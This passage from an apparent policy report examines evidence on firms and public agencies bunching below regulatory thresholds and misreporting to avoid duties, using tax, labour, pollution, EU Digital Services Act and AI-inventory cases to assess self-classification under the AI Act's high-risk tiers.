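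The records fit this account. Voluntary registration was more common among firms with high input costs, few sales to consumers and little competition, which makes it easier to pass the tax on. A one-standard-deviation difference in any of these features was associated with a difference of four or five percentage points in the probability of registering. Among firms unlikely to register voluntarily, clustering was stronger for those with low input costs, many sales to consumers and strong competition.

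The British figures show that a stricter regime can burden one firm and benefit another. Only the firms that would lose from it cluster below the threshold. An overseer who sees many firms enter voluntarily can't conclude that the rest are honest, since the volunteers had no reason to stay out.

### Effects far from the cut-off

Even the strongest clusters look small when expressed as the width of the band above the limit that would normally contain that many firms. If Miglino and Roma used the same 5% window for the flat-tax estimate as for their placebo tests, the surplus at €65,000 equals all the firms expected within about €940 above the limit, a band 1.4% as wide as the limit itself. The equivalent band is 0.6–1% for charities at the $100,000 limit and 1.6% for companies at the $75 million limit. On these numbers, a threshold would barely change the population of the upper tier.

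Two studies suggest that it can change much more. In France, many labour rules start at 50 employees, and the number of firms drops sharply at that size. Luis Garicano, Claire Lelarge and John Van Reenen, in *Firm Size Distortions and the Productivity Distribution* (2016), fitted a model of the whole economy to French firms from 1995 to 2007. They estimated that the rules cost firms the equivalent of a 2.3% tax on labour and cost the economy 3.4% of GDP, mostly because French wages don't fall enough to offset the cost to firms. With fully flexible wages, the loss would be 1.3% of GDP. The estimates depend on the model, and some firms that report 49 employees may have more.

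*Policy Thresholds as Growth Barriers* (Jysmä, Benzarti and Harju, 2026) studies a Finnish payroll tax threshold. From 1973 to 2009, firms with a lot of capital relative to their wage bill paid a higher rate, usually by 2–2.5 percentage points, once the yearly depreciation of their equipment and buildings passed a limit, most recently €50,500. Jysmä and colleagues estimated that 18% of the firms that would have crossed the limit stayed below it. Estimates using other comparison groups were 20% and 26%.

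The effect builds up because a firm that holds back starts the next year smaller and misses the growth that would have followed. Suppose that each year 2% of small firms would grow past a threshold and 20% of large ones would shrink below it. In the long run, about 91 firms in every 1,000 would be large. If the threshold prevents 18% of the upward moves, that number falls by one-sixth, to about 76. Many of the missing firms would have been far above the threshold, so bunching estimates, which cover only firms near it, would not count them.

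In Finland, the number of firms above the threshold was about 18% lower than it would have been without the tax, and the shortfall extended to firms more than eight times the threshold. Jysmä and colleagues could test this because Finland abolished the threshold. They used only 2005–2007 data to predict how firms would be distributed without the threshold, and the prediction closely matched the distribution observed in 2011–2013. The financial crisis fell between those periods, so some of the agreement may be coincidence, but few bunching studies can compare their counterfactual with observed data at all.

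Most of the response seems to have been real. Depreciation followed the same pattern in firms' audited accounts as in their tax returns, and Jysmä and colleagues found no sign that firms had split up, rented equipment or outsourced work to stay below the limit.

The Finnish study also shows that evaluating a tier by comparing firms above and below it before and after a reform can mislead. That comparison suggested that the tax had almost no effect on firms, because it treated firms that had held back to stay below the threshold as unaffected. After correcting for these firms, Jysmä and colleagues found that the tax had reduced employment, capital and value added in affected firms by about 10%.

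| Threshold | Study and data | Size of the response | Implied or known cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Italy, €65,000 revenue (flat tax) | Miglino and Roma, 2022 | 29% surplus | €3,838 |
| Italy, €400,000 revenue in services, €700,000 elsewhere (bookkeeping) | Miglino and Roma, 2022 | 3.7% and 2.3% surplus | €7,709 and €10,075 |
| Italy, €4 million assets (auditors) | Miglino and Roma, 2022 | 8.6% surplus | €17,119 |
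| Italy, €4 million revenue (auditors) | Miglino and Roma, 2022 | 1.3% surplus | €18,298 |
| Italy, 20 employees (auditors) | Miglino and Roma, 2022 | 13% surplus, hard to tell from chance | €21,721 |
| Italy, 15 employees (dismissal rules) | Miglino and Roma, 2022 | 9% surplus, hard to tell from chance | €11,743 |
| Italy, 50 employees (several duties) | Miglino and Roma, 2022 | None | None |
| France, 50 employees (labour rules) | Garicano, Lelarge and Van Reenen, 1995–2007 | Sharp drop at 50 | Equal to a 2.3% tax on labour |
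| Finland, €50,500 depreciation (payroll tax) | Jysmä and colleagues, 2005–2007 | 18% fewer firms above the limit | Payroll tax 2–2.5 points higher |
| US, $75 million float (auditor's attestation) | Dharmapala, 2003–2015 | 151 extra reports, about 13%; only 5 after 2009 | No estimate |
| US, $25 million float (disclosure) | Ewens and colleagues, 1994–2007 | Marginal company at $27 million | $26,000 a year |
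| US, $75 million float (attestation and filing deadlines) | Ewens and colleagues, 2003–2007 | Marginal company at $95 million | $122,000 a year |
| US, $700 million float (relief for new companies) | Ewens and colleagues, 2012–2018 | Marginal company at $838 million | $713,000 a year |
| US charities, $100,000 receipts (long form) | Marx, fiscal years before 2008 | Reported income cut by $600–1,000 | About the same amount, largely one-off |
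| US charities, zero net assets (no rule) | Homonoff and colleagues, 2005–2015 | 0.2% of all charities | Lost donations |
| UK, VAT registration | Liu and colleagues, 2004–2014 | Clear cluster, but 43% of companies below register | Varies; negative for some firms |

### What makes clustering strong

A bigger jump in duties should produce a bigger cluster, but the Italian cost figures can't confirm this because Miglino and Roma calculated most of them from the clusters, so the two necessarily move together. Thresholds whose consequences changed provide better evidence. Before 2012, companies with a float below $700 million gained only 15 extra days to file their reports, and Ewens and colleagues found no clustering there. Clustering appeared after Congress gave new companies below that line a package of exemptions. In Italy, a small cluster was forming near €85,000 of revenue in 2022, just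 before the government raised the flat-tax limit to that amount.

Firms also cluster more below a threshold when they can easily change the measure it uses. The Italian auditor rule allows a rough test because the same duty applies to all three measures: assets, revenue and staff numbers. Companies clustered much more clearly below the asset limit than below the revenue limit. They may find it easier to delay a purchase or pay down a loan before the accounts close than to give up sales. But different companies may be near each limit, and the window for assets was twice as wide in percentage terms. Clusters below the staff limit are faint, perhaps because staff numbers come in whole people and are harder to adjust.

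The evidence on weak checking is more limited. Miglino and Roma suggest that tax evasion makes revenue and assets easier to manipulate than staff numbers, and Liu and colleagues found signs that some British firms stay below the VAT threshold by underreporting sales. Neither study compares similar firms under strict and lax inspection, so neither shows how much of the clustering better checks would remove.

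Spain's €6 million revenue threshold resembles an oversight tier more than the others do, because the tax authority monitors firms more closely above it. Miguel Almunia and David Lopez-Rodriguez studied it in *Under the Radar* (2018), and Liu and colleagues describe the spike in firms just below it as sharper than the British one. Firms apparently limit their reported size to avoid scrutiny as well as tax.

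Experience with a rule can also reduce avoidance. The charities Marx studied stopped avoiding the long form after they had filed it once, and clustering at $75 million faded as companies grew used to the auditing rules. Avoidance may therefore be more common under a new scheme than an old one. The Finnish result is evidence against this, since a barrier that stays in place for decades keeps reducing the number of firms above it.

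### How far the comparison with AI tiers holds

The duties for high-risk AI systems seem costly enough that firms would try to avoid them. Italian companies clustered below the asset limit to save about €17,000 in auditors' fees. Mills cites a higher estimate than that even for a provider that already has quality management in place. Providers' own estimates are higher still, but they may be too high. In a 2021 summary of their work, Ewens and colleagues reported costs 10–70% below those in earlier research and surveys, partly because companies exaggerate when they hope for lighter rules and partly because compliance also brings benefits.

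If providers behave like Marx's charities, understatement will be concentrated among those launching their first high-risk product, as the theory predicts.

AI tiers based on judgement are also easier to manipulate than most of the variables in these studies. A self-employed Italian must turn down work or hide it to stay below €65,000, whereas a provider that calls a ranked list "preparatory" loses no sales if the authority accepts the description. The closest parallel is a listed company that relabels a large shareholder as an insider. Many firms near a size threshold probably don't move below it because they would have to give something up, and this deterrent is weaker when the tier depends on how a system is described.

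Other differences should make AI providers more cautious. Staying small is legal, but a provider that misclassifies a system to escape the high-risk rules can be fined. A firm with €66,000 of revenue is also just above a threshold, so a small adjustment to a number is enough to bring it below. The provider of a hiring tool that scores every applicant would have to misdescribe the product's main function, which is harder to defend.

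Providers also have less to gain from accepting the high-risk label than British firms have from registering for VAT voluntarily. A firm that registers gets money back, and its business customers lose nothing, whereas a provider that accepts the label gets no refund and its customers take on duties of their own. There is therefore little reason to expect anything like 43% of the providers with a valid exemption to give it up.

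Growth barriers would work differently for AI providers. A firm faces a size threshold every year as it grows, while a provider classifies a product before launch and again when the product changes. The equivalent of the missing Finnish firms would be high-risk products that nobody develops. Like real responses, these missing products would leave a gap in the register that an observer could mistake for understatement.

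The AI Act has some ordinary size thresholds, and the Italian evidence applies more directly to these. The Act sets lower maximum fines for small and medium-sized firms, which European rules usually define as having fewer than 250 employees. Miglino and Roma found an 8% surplus of firms just below that threshold, but the surplus was hard to distinguish from chance and implied a cost of only €244 per firm. Few companies are likely to stop hiring just to lower the cap on a fine they don't expect to pay.

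## What audits and outside records reveal about false reports

Firms may cluster below a threshold because they changed their behavior or because they reported falsely. To tell the two apart, a researcher needs a second measurement of the same quantity from a source that the firm doesn't control. Tax auditors, payroll records, chimney tests and satellites have all provided such measurements.

### Danish income that only the taxpayer reports

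*Unwilling or Unable to Cheat?* (Kleven, Knudsen and colleagues, 2011) describes an experiment in which the Danish tax agency drew a representative sample of more than 40,000 taxpayers. The agency thoroughly audited a randomly chosen half and did not audit the rest. A year later, it sent letters threatening an audit to randomly chosen people in both halves.

The working-paper version of *Unwilling or unable to cheat?* found that third parties such as employers and banks report 95% of all Danish income to the tax agency. The evasion rate was 0.3% on that income and 37% on income that only the taxpayer reported.

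Of every 100 kroner of income, third parties also reported 95. People hid roughly 0.3 of those 95 kroner and almost 2 of the other 5. Overall evasion was about 2%, and nearly nine-tenths of it came from the 5% of income that no third party reported. According to NBER's *Evidence from a Tax Audit Experiment in Denmark*, Kleven and colleagues conclude that evasion is low in rich countries more because of third-party reporting than because of any moral reluctance to cheat.

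The experiment randomised audits and letters, but not the kind of income people had. People with a lot of self-reported income are often self-employed, and they may differ from wage earners in their attitude to risk or in how well they keep their books. The letters provide better evidence on whether the chance of detection affects reporting, because recipients were chosen at random. Kleven and colleagues found that the letters raised self-reported income, especially when they stated a higher probability of an audit, but had no effect on income that third parties had already reported. This fits the theory that people weigh the gain from underreporting against the chance of detection, although the threat of an audit may also make careless people check their figures.

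Auditors can't find every cash payment, so the true evasion rate on self-reported income was probably above 37%, although some of what they found will have been honest mistakes. The figure also measures the share of money that went unreported rather than the share of people who underreported. A few taxpayers who hide everything would produce a similar total to many who hide a third, so the figure can't be used to estimate how many AI providers would claim the wrong tier.

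### French firms with two staff numbers

French tax returns show a peak in the number of firms reporting 49 employees, then a sharp drop at 50. Askenazy, Breda and colleagues (*Do French companies under-report their workforce at 49 employees*, 2022) checked whether the firms at the peak really had 49 employees by comparing the numbers firms reported in their tax returns with staff numbers from payroll records. The peak was far weaker in the payroll records, and they concluded that a significant proportion of firms knowingly declare too few people.

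Two records can differ for innocent reasons. French law counts part-time staff as fractions of a person and leaves out apprentices, so a firm with 53 people on its payroll may correctly declare 49. These differences should affect firms of every size, so they don't explain why the declared numbers cluster at one value.

The firms' behaviour is further evidence. At 50 employees, a firm takes on duties such as setting up a works council and a profit-sharing scheme. *Do French companies under-report their workforce at 49 employees* reports that compliance with these duties follows the number a firm declares rather than its actual workforce. A firm that has 55 workers but declares 49 behaves like a firm below the threshold.

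This changes how to read the earlier estimate that the French rules cost 3.4% of GDP, which assumed that firms stay small to avoid the rules and that larger firms obey them. If a firm hires 55 workers but reports only 49, the economy loses little output, while the workers lose their council and their share of profits. IPP's *Do firms under-report their workforce as having 49 employees*, a summary from the institute that published the study, urges caution about cost estimates that assume full compliance. Some firms probably do stop hiring at 49, so the estimate may have some basis even if it is too high.

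Like Denmark, France had an outside record, but it did much less to stop firms from reporting falsely. In Denmark, the tax agency checks returns against third-party reports, and taxpayers know this. In France, the payroll records existed for other purposes, and Askenazy and colleagues blame the false numbers partly on a lack of means for oversight. A record therefore deters false reports only if the overseer routinely compares the two. For AI tiers, a database that nobody checks reports against would have the same weakness as the French payroll files.

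### Who chooses and pays the checker

An overseer without its own records can require the firm to hire an auditor. In the Indian state of Gujarat, industrial plants with high pollution potential had to submit a yearly environmental audit, and each plant chose and paid its auditor. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues tested a different arrangement in 473 plants over two years (*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, 2013).

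About half the plants kept the old system. For the others, the researchers assigned auditors at random and paid them a fixed fee from a central pool. Independent engineers then repeated a random selection of the auditors' measurements at the same plants, which is called a backcheck. In the second year, auditors in the new system also earned more if their readings were accurate.

Under the old system, auditors systematically reported emissions just below the legal limit. They reported that only 7% of plants exceeded the limit for airborne particles, while backchecks put the true share at 59%. Even if every violation they reported was real, the auditors passed about 88% of the plants that broke the limit. Researchers can rarely calculate a rate of understatement directly, but they can here because the backchecks show how many plants actually exceeded the limit.

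The new system made auditors about 80% less likely to pass a plant that was over a limit. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, a Harvard Business School summary for managers, instead describes audits as 80% more likely to be falsely favourable when the plant chose and paid the auditor. That understates the result, because an 80% fall means false passes were about five times as common under the old system.

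Some auditors worked under both arrangements and reported more truthfully under the new one, so the difference can't come only from honest auditors replacing dishonest ones. The false reports had also let plants pollute more. Once the regulator received accurate readings, plants in the new system cut their pollution by about 0.2 standard deviations, a fifth of the typical spread between plants, and the worst polluters accounted for most of the reduction.

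The trial changed how auditors were chosen, where their pay came from and how their results were checked, all at once, so it doesn't show how much each change contributed. An AI regulator that copied only the central payment pool might get much less than the full effect. Gujarat's regulator could also shut down plants, and accurate reports would probably have mattered less to plants without that threat.

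Evidence from China suggests that a regulated party can pay a checker it did not choose by giving it other business. Outside firms operate China's air-monitoring stations, and which firm a city is assigned is unrelated to the city's earlier economy or pollution. *Strategic Capture of Monitors* (2026) studies other contracts that cities signed with the firm running their monitors. A reform of the monitoring system increased this business where officials were still eligible for promotion, but had no effect where they were 58 or older. Measured pollution fell around the time cities signed the contracts.

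Pollution readings may have dropped because the contract paid for a real clean-up, so the drop doesn't by itself prove that the firm favoured its customer. The link with promotion is more suspicious, because an official seeking promotion gains from a good reading whether or not the air is clean. An overseer that assigns auditors to AI providers would face the same problem if the auditors could also sell consulting work to those providers.

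### Accurate readings that mislead

Under the US Clean Air Act, some monitoring stations measure air quality only once every six days, on a public schedule. Using satellite data, Zou (2021) found in *Unwatched Pollution* that the air around these stations was significantly dirtier on the days they weren't recording.

According to Slashdot's *Poorly Devised Regulation Lets Firms Pollute With Abandon* (2021), which reposts a press summary of the study, Zou compiled daily satellite readings near 1,200 monitoring sites from 2001 to 2013. Depending on the year, 30–50% of the sites reported only every sixth day, and the air near them was 1.6% cleaner on those days. When a station closed, pollution on its former monitoring days soon rose to match other days, so a natural six-day pattern in weather or traffic is unlikely to explain the gap.

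If pollution is 1.6% higher on the five days in six that aren't measured, the official average is about 1.3% too low. This error is small for most places but can matter where pollution is close to the legal limit. The gap was larger during periods of high pollution, when a city was more likely to break the rules. The American Economic Association, which published the study, notes that the counties with the largest gaps tend to have a lot of wood-product manufacturing and mining.

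Zou also found that cities issued more air-quality warnings on monitored days, which suggests that local governments helped coordinate the reductions. Satellites measure particles in the whole column of air, not just at ground level, and their data can't show which factory or official was responsible.

Nobody in this case needed to falsify a reading. The air really did get cleaner in response to monitoring, but only while it was being measured. The record was accurate for one day in six and misleading about the rest, so an audit that only checked whether the instruments worked would have found nothing wrong.

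A record can also look clean because the monitor was off when readings would have been bad. In *What's Missing in Environmental (Self-)Monitoring*, Mu, Rubin and Zou (2021) developed a statistical test for shutdowns that look strategic and applied it to more than 1,300 American monitors. They found clusters of suspicious monitors in 14 metropolitan areas. The test can't prove intent in any single case, but it shows that missing data can be evidence. If an overseer treats gaps in an AI provider's usage logs as neutral, the provider has a reason to create them.

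### User counts under the Digital Services Act

The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) places its strictest duties on online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million average monthly users in the EU. These services must assess and reduce the risks they pose to society, submit to independent audits and give researchers access to data. Each service publishes its own user count every six months. The duties start only after the European Commission designates the service. The Commission may base this decision on the published count, figures it requests or, as the DSA Observatory's *On the importance of “average monthly active recipients” (AMAR)* (2026) explains, any other information available to it.

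Telegram, a messaging app with large public channels, reported 41 million EU users in February 2024. In the update due that August, it said only that it had "significantly fewer than 45 million". Akkoc (2024) reports in *Telegram could face greater EU scrutiny* that the Commission admitted to "doubts" about the company's claims and asked for a precise figure. The Joint Research Centre, the Commission's in-house science service, also began its own estimate. But any breach of the reporting rules was a matter for the Belgian regulator, because Telegram's legal representative is in Belgium.

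In a written answer to the European Parliament, Virkkunen (2025), the Commission's executive vice-president responsible for technology, confirmed that the Commission still had not designated Telegram and that Belgium was supervising it. Via Baltica's *Estonia* reports that Estonia's justice minister called for designation in December 2025, citing an independent count that put Telegram clearly above the threshold. Telegram's *User guidance for the EU Digital Services Act* repeats the phrase "significantly fewer than 45 million" for February 2026 and adds that only some "non-essential elements" of the app may count as an online platform.

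Telegram was still not designated in July 2026, when Karadzic and Alvarado Rincón examined its status in *What a Growing Telegram Disinformation Network Reveals About the DSA* (2026). They note that it has passed one billion users worldwide. It had a little over 900 million in 2024, so if European use had grown at the same rate, 41 million users would have become about 45.6 million. This estimate is rough, because the worldwide total includes people who use Telegram only for private messages and European growth may have been slower.

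A count slightly below the threshold is weak evidence of a false report by itself. ChatGPT's search function, which the DSA treats as a search engine, had almost the same count a year after Telegram did. Search Engine Land reports that OpenAI declared 41.3 million users for the six months to March 2025, up from 11.2 million in the previous six months. In October 2025, OpenAI published a figure of 120.4 million, according to Agence Europe's *With its 120 million monthly users, ChatGPT could be included in platforms*. The count of 41.3 million was close to the threshold only because fast-growing use had not yet passed it. Telegram is harder to judge because it stopped publishing numbers, although Discord (2026), a chat platform, likewise states only that its count is "well below 45 million".

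On 31 August 2026, the European Commission designated ChatGPT, Reddit and the gaming platform Roblox under the Digital Services Act. All three had declared that they met the threshold, according to the Commission's *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*. *ChatGPT faces EU risk rules after declaring 159.1 million users* (Rijo, 2026) gives Roblox's count as 46.6 million, so at least one company reported a number barely above the threshold when a slightly lower one would have avoided designation. The newest figure in OpenAI's *EU Digital Services Act (DSA)* is 185.6 million for the six months to 30 September 2026.

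Even that figure covers only searches. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026) point out in *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* that search users are a fraction of the people who use ChatGPT in the EU. How the service is defined doesn't affect the tier when the service is this large, but it may decide the tier of a smaller service that mixes a regulated feature with unregulated ones.

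The fashion retailer Zalando sells its own stock alongside goods from other sellers, and only hosting those sellers makes it an online platform under the DSA. It claimed about 30 million users, based on the value of the other sellers' sales. The Commission counted all 83 million people who used the site. According to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *The General Court dismisses Zalando’s appeal* (2025), the General Court accepted the higher number because Zalando couldn't tell which visitors had seen other sellers' products. The company had not lied, but it lacked a record that would have supported its lower figure.

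Adult sites have disputed their user counts. In December 2023, the European Commission designated Pornhub, Stripchat and XVideos as Very Large Online Platforms after investigating their user numbers (CDE Almería, *European Commission designates second set of Very Large Online Platforms*). Pornhub went to court, claiming it had 32 million users as of January 2024 (BBC, *Pornhub challenges EU over online content rules*). The web-analytics firm Similarweb puts the number at around 75 million. Pornhub replied that Similarweb's data and methods deserve the same scrutiny as its own (Biometric Update, *Adult content sites maneuver to escape VLOP designation under EU’s DSA*).

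Pornhub has a point that private browsing makes visitors hard to count. A company quoted by Brussels Signal (2025) said that repeat visits in private mode look like new people, which would have left it guessing at a number "ranging from roughly one to triple". With a range that wide, a site could choose a figure on either side of the threshold without inventing anything. After the designations, the porn sites' declared EU numbers fell sharply, and heise online's *Digital Services Act* reports that observers consider them far too low. The Commission has since revoked Stripchat's designation, and Pornhub's case was still pending in July 2026.

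| Service | Declared or claimed EU users | Other figures | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Telegram | 41 million in February 2024; no exact number since | Independent count above 45 million | Not designated as of July 2026 |
| Pornhub | 32 million in January 2024 | Over 45 million (Commission); about 75 million (Similarweb) | Designated in 2023; court case pending |
| Zalando | About 30 million | Over 83 million for the whole site | Designated in 2023; upheld in 2025 |
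| Roblox | 46.6 million | None needed | Designated in August 2026 |
| ChatGPT search | 159.1 million, later 185.6 million | None needed | Designated in August 2026 |

The Commission overruled Pornhub but not Telegram, and the available records may help explain why. Outside firms estimate traffic to ordinary websites, but much of Telegram's use takes place inside its app, where only the company can easily separate people who read public channels from people who send private messages. Under the Zalando ruling, the Commission could count everyone whom Telegram can't show to be a purely private user, though it would still need a credible total to start from.

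The Commission could also give companies less choice in how they count users by adopting a binding method, as the DSA allows. It has instead relied on non-binding guidance, and *EU deprioritizes setting out key calculation of tech company user numbers* (Brandstätter and Bertuzzi, 2026) reported in February 2026 that the Commission had given the work a lower priority. Without a binding method, an outsider who finds a low count can't easily tell whether the company misreported or merely chose the most convenient definition.

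### When the tier depends on purpose

These studies all concern measurable quantities (kroner, employees, particles or users). False reports were rare where the overseer used an independent record, and common where the regulated party held the only record or paid the person who checked it. The AI Act's exemption for hiring tools looks more like the second situation, because only the provider tells the authority what a tool is for.

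An authority can still check parts of the provider's claim, such as whether the software scores applicants, as a tax agency would check a wage. Advertising is also useful evidence, because a provider wants customers to know that its tool picks out the best applicants. An employer's wage report is useful for much the same reason, since wages reduce the employer's taxable profit and it has little reason to understate them.

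The comparison with wages fails in one respect, because the provider writes the advertisement and the assessment and can change both. Records that employers create while using the tool are harder for the provider to change. If a provider has no figures on how often recruiters depart from its ranking, an authority could follow the Zalando approach and presume that the ranking influences their decisions.

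In Gujarat, a second team measured the same chimney, and a large gap between the readings pointed to a false report. A test such as "materially influencing" can't be checked by measurement in this way. If two honest lawyers would disagree about 20 product files in every 100, a backcheck that contradicts 20 of 100 assessments doesn't indicate dishonesty. A reviewer who wants to please the provider can also choose the favourable reading in all 20 cases without stating anything false.

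Independent payment may therefore matter even more for judgements than for measurements, because a biased opinion is much harder to expose than an invented number. New York City's hiring law requires an independent bias audit, but employers still choose and pay the auditor, as plants did under Gujarat's old system. To use backchecks under that law, or for exemptions under the AI Act, an overseer would first have to measure how often unpaid reviewers agree about the same tool.

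## What AI inventories, registers and user studies show so far

The EU has no exemption records yet because its high-risk duties begin only in December 2027. The United States has several years of comparable records. Public agencies and private employers there classify their own AI under rules based on how they use it, and most place few systems in the higher tier. A low count can mean that few risky systems exist, that organizations misread the rule, or that they chose the lower tier because it suited them.

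### California's count rose from zero to six

A 2023 California law requires state agencies to report their "high-risk automated decision systems". These assist or replace human judgement in decisions with a legal or similarly significant effect, for example on education, employment or criminal justice. In the first round, 198 of 204 agencies answered and none reported one, according to the California Department of Technology's *High-Risk Automated Decision System* (2025).

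Reporters at CalMatters (2025), a Californian news organisation, pointed to systems that seemed to fit the definition. The corrections department uses software called COMPAS to score prisoners. In 2020, the employment department used fraud scores when it paused unemployment benefits for 1.1 million people, about 600,000 of whom turned out to have legitimate claims. Jonathan Porat, the state's chief technology officer, told CalMatters that the technology department relied on agencies to report accurately and did not know whether or how they used the software they had bought.

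In the second round, by contrast, the California Department of Technology's *High-Risk Automated Decision System Inventory* (2026) lists six high-risk systems in use. The corrections department uses three, including COMPAS, the state university uses two to monitor exams and detect AI-written work, and the employment department uses one to detect fraud. According to KPBS's *California admits using high-risk AI* (2026), the state had used some of these for years, and COMPAS for at least a decade. Agencies had therefore understated every one of these older systems in the first round, although there were only a handful.

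Strategic underreporting does not explain the COMPAS case well. State regulations require the corrections department to use the tool, so nobody could have hoped to keep it secret. The high-risk label also added little work under this law, since an agency mainly had to describe the system, its data and its safeguards. Misreading or inattention seems more likely. The employment department's case is harder to judge. It refused to tell CalMatters whether it still used the fraud algorithm, saying that details would help criminals. That concern would be a motive for silence even if the label added no work.

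The technology department attributes the higher count to more thorough checks, including meetings with agencies. But it met only with agencies that had already declared a high-risk system. Such meetings can lead to a declared system being taken off the list, but they are unlikely to uncover a system that another agency left out. Ten agencies declared high-risk systems at some stage, and six later withdrew their declarations. At least one withdrawal looks correct, because the finance department's system analysed draft laws and made no decisions about individuals.

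Under the theory of self-reporting, an overseer should concentrate on claims to the lower tier. California did the opposite, so six is a minimum. The meetings also can't explain why agencies that declared nothing in the first round made declarations in the second. The press coverage may have prompted them, but the only evidence for that is the timing.

### Federal agencies declare a smaller share as high-impact

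In 2024, American federal agencies classified 351 AI uses, or 16.5% of their combined inventory, as affecting people's rights or safety. In 2025 they classified 445, or 12.3%, as high-impact. Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) notes that the test changed between the two counts. The 2024 test covered AI that controlled or "significantly influenced" an outcome, while the 2025 test covers only AI that is a principal basis for it.

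The inventory changed too much for the falling high-impact share to show growing understatement. NASA went from 18 entries to 425 and calls only one of them high-impact. According to FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB*, the agency attributed the increase to fuller reporting of research projects, not greater use of AI. Without NASA, the high-impact share in 2025 would have been 13.9%.

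The total also depends on what agencies have to list. *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025), from the White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB), lets agencies report ordinary commercial AI products in bulk. This keeps many routine tools out of the total, so the high-impact share is larger than it would be in a full count. The 2024 starting point is also uncertain. Global Government Forum's *Number of AI use cases in the US federal government* gives 1,757 uses, while the Brookings percentages imply about 2,130.

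Tracking the same uses from year to year avoids some of these problems. Brookings matched more than 1,000 uses by agency and name. Of the 207 in the higher tier in 2024, 175 stayed there and 32 left it, while eight others moved up. If no matched use had changed tier, the high-impact share in 2025 would have been 13.0% instead of 12.3%, so relabelling these uses explains less than one percentage point of the 4.2-point fall. The narrower test may also have led agencies to give new entries lower labels, but those entries have no earlier label for comparison.

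Downgrades outnumbered upgrades by four to one. A narrower test lowers labels even when every official is honest, so this imbalance is weaker evidence of strategic understatement than it would be under a fixed definition. In more than half of the downgrades, the agency said the AI was not the principal basis for a decision.

Nine of the 32 were law-enforcement uses at the Justice Department, some of which help FBI field offices sort incoming threats by urgency. Even if an FBI agent makes every final decision about a threat, a low ranking can delay when anyone looks at it. Sorelle Friedler, a computer scientist who worked on the Biden administration's AI policies, told FedScoop that the phrase could confuse some officials and give others a loophole. Friedler helped shape the policy that this one replaced, but her objection fits the FBI example.

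The 2025 inventory also has a category for the 110 uses that agencies presumed to be high-impact and then decided were not. If all 110 decisions were wrong, agencies would have understated about 20% of the 555 uses that were either presumed or declared high-impact. This ceiling applies only to those 555 uses. If an agency never considered whether a use was high-impact, it would have entered the use as an ordinary one, and the 110 would not include it.

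Comparisons between agencies can suggest underreporting but don't prove it. The Department of Veterans Affairs declared 215 of its 367 AI uses high-impact, almost half the federal total of high-impact uses. The Department of Health and Human Services has the largest inventory, with 447 uses, but declared very few high-impact. Some difference is expected, because Veterans Affairs runs hospitals while much of the health department's work is research, funding and regulation. An outsider would have to examine the health department's individual uses to find out how much of the gap its mission explains.

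### What agencies changed when the duties began

Agencies had until 3 April 2026 to put safeguards in place for their high-impact uses or stop using them. Brookings found that more than 85% of the deployed high-impact uses in the 2025 inventory were missing some of the required information about safeguards. The deadline gave agencies a stronger reason to relabel uses as not high-impact, and the definition of high-impact stayed the same. Label changes around the deadline are therefore a better test of strategic underreporting than the changes from 2024 to 2025.

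Some agencies relabeled AI systems. The Environmental Protection Agency downgraded a records-management system, and its inventory page dates one revised file to 7 April, four days after the deadline (EPA, 2026). FedScoop's *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready* describes this and other changes in the spring. FedScoop's *Homeland Security’s updated AI inventory raises more questions than it answers* (2026) covers the Department of Homeland Security's July revision.

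| Agency and use | Change | Effect on duties |
|---|---|---|
| Environmental Protection Agency, records management | High-impact to not high-impact | No longer apply |
| Energy Department, two Microsoft Copilot tools at one laboratory | High-impact to not high-impact | No longer apply |
| Veterans Affairs, four uses | Deployed to pre-deployment or retired | Do not apply |
| Customs and Border Protection, mobile identity tool for travellers | High-impact to "presumed high-impact but determined not"; no reason given | No longer apply |
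| Homeland Security, search tool for visa records | Same change; described as not a principal basis for decisions | No longer apply |
| Immigration and Customs Enforcement, licence-plate tool | Operational to pilot; no reason given | Do not apply to limited pilots |
| Immigration and Customs Enforcement, absconding score and CV screening | Retired | Do not apply |
| Transportation Security Administration, "Answer Engine" | Raised to high-impact | Now apply |

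Several of the downgrades could be honest corrections. An office assistant such as Copilot is not obviously a principal basis for decisions about anyone's rights, and officials facing a deadline reread a definition they may have applied carelessly the first time. The visa tool's downgrade is more doubtful. Homeland Security calls the tool an advanced search function, but officers who screen applications use its facial recognition to detect fraud.

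Customs and Border Protection downgraded its identity tool without giving a reason and erased the safeguard entries it had already filled in. Tom Bowman of the Center for Democracy & Technology, an advocacy group, called this possibly the most troubling entry in the revision. If the agency had already done most of the safeguard work, the lower label spared it little beyond future monitoring and public questions, so saving effort would be a weak motive. The deletion also removed the information an outsider would need to check the downgrade.

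Retiring a tool is a real response if staff stop using it. Since 2019, the immigration agency had used a score that rated how likely people were to abscond while their cases were pending, and retiring it removed whatever risk it posed. The licence-plate tool's move back to pilot status is harder to interpret. The agency had reported the tool as operational since September 2025, and the new status means little if officers still use it as widely as before.

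The table contains 12 uses that agencies downgraded, withdrew or moved back to a pilot, equal to about 3% of the 445 declared high-impact in 2025. Even if all these changes were strategic, the deadline did not prompt agencies to move many uses out of the higher tier. One reason may be that agencies could keep the high-impact label and meet its requirements late. An agency that expects no penalty for doing so has little reason to relabel. Homeland Security published its safeguards more than three months after the deadline, and other departments had posted no update when FedScoop asked in April.

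Canada's federal scheme gives outsiders more information, because departments publish the results of their impact assessments. But a department completes the questionnaire only if it judges that its system automates an administrative decision. If it judges otherwise, it publishes no score, so even a complete analysis of scores near the cut-offs would miss that system.

### New York employers that publish nothing

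For *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024), 155 students searched the websites of 391 employers for the bias audits and candidate notices that New York City's hiring law requires. They searched in late 2023, a few months after the law took effect, and found 18 audits and 13 notices. Of the 267 employers advertising jobs in the city, 14 had posted an audit.

The sample came mostly from employers that recruit Cornell University graduates, so it provides little evidence about low-wage jobs. Each student spent up to half an hour on an employer, and they missed audits that two employers supplied when the researchers later wrote to them.

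Wright and colleagues list seven possible reasons for a missing audit:

- the employer uses no automated hiring tool;
- it uses one but has not heard of the law;
- it has decided that the law does not cover its tool;
- it is still looking or waiting for an auditor;
- it has an audit but keeps it private to limit its legal risk;
- it has an audit and sends its notices to candidates by email or post;
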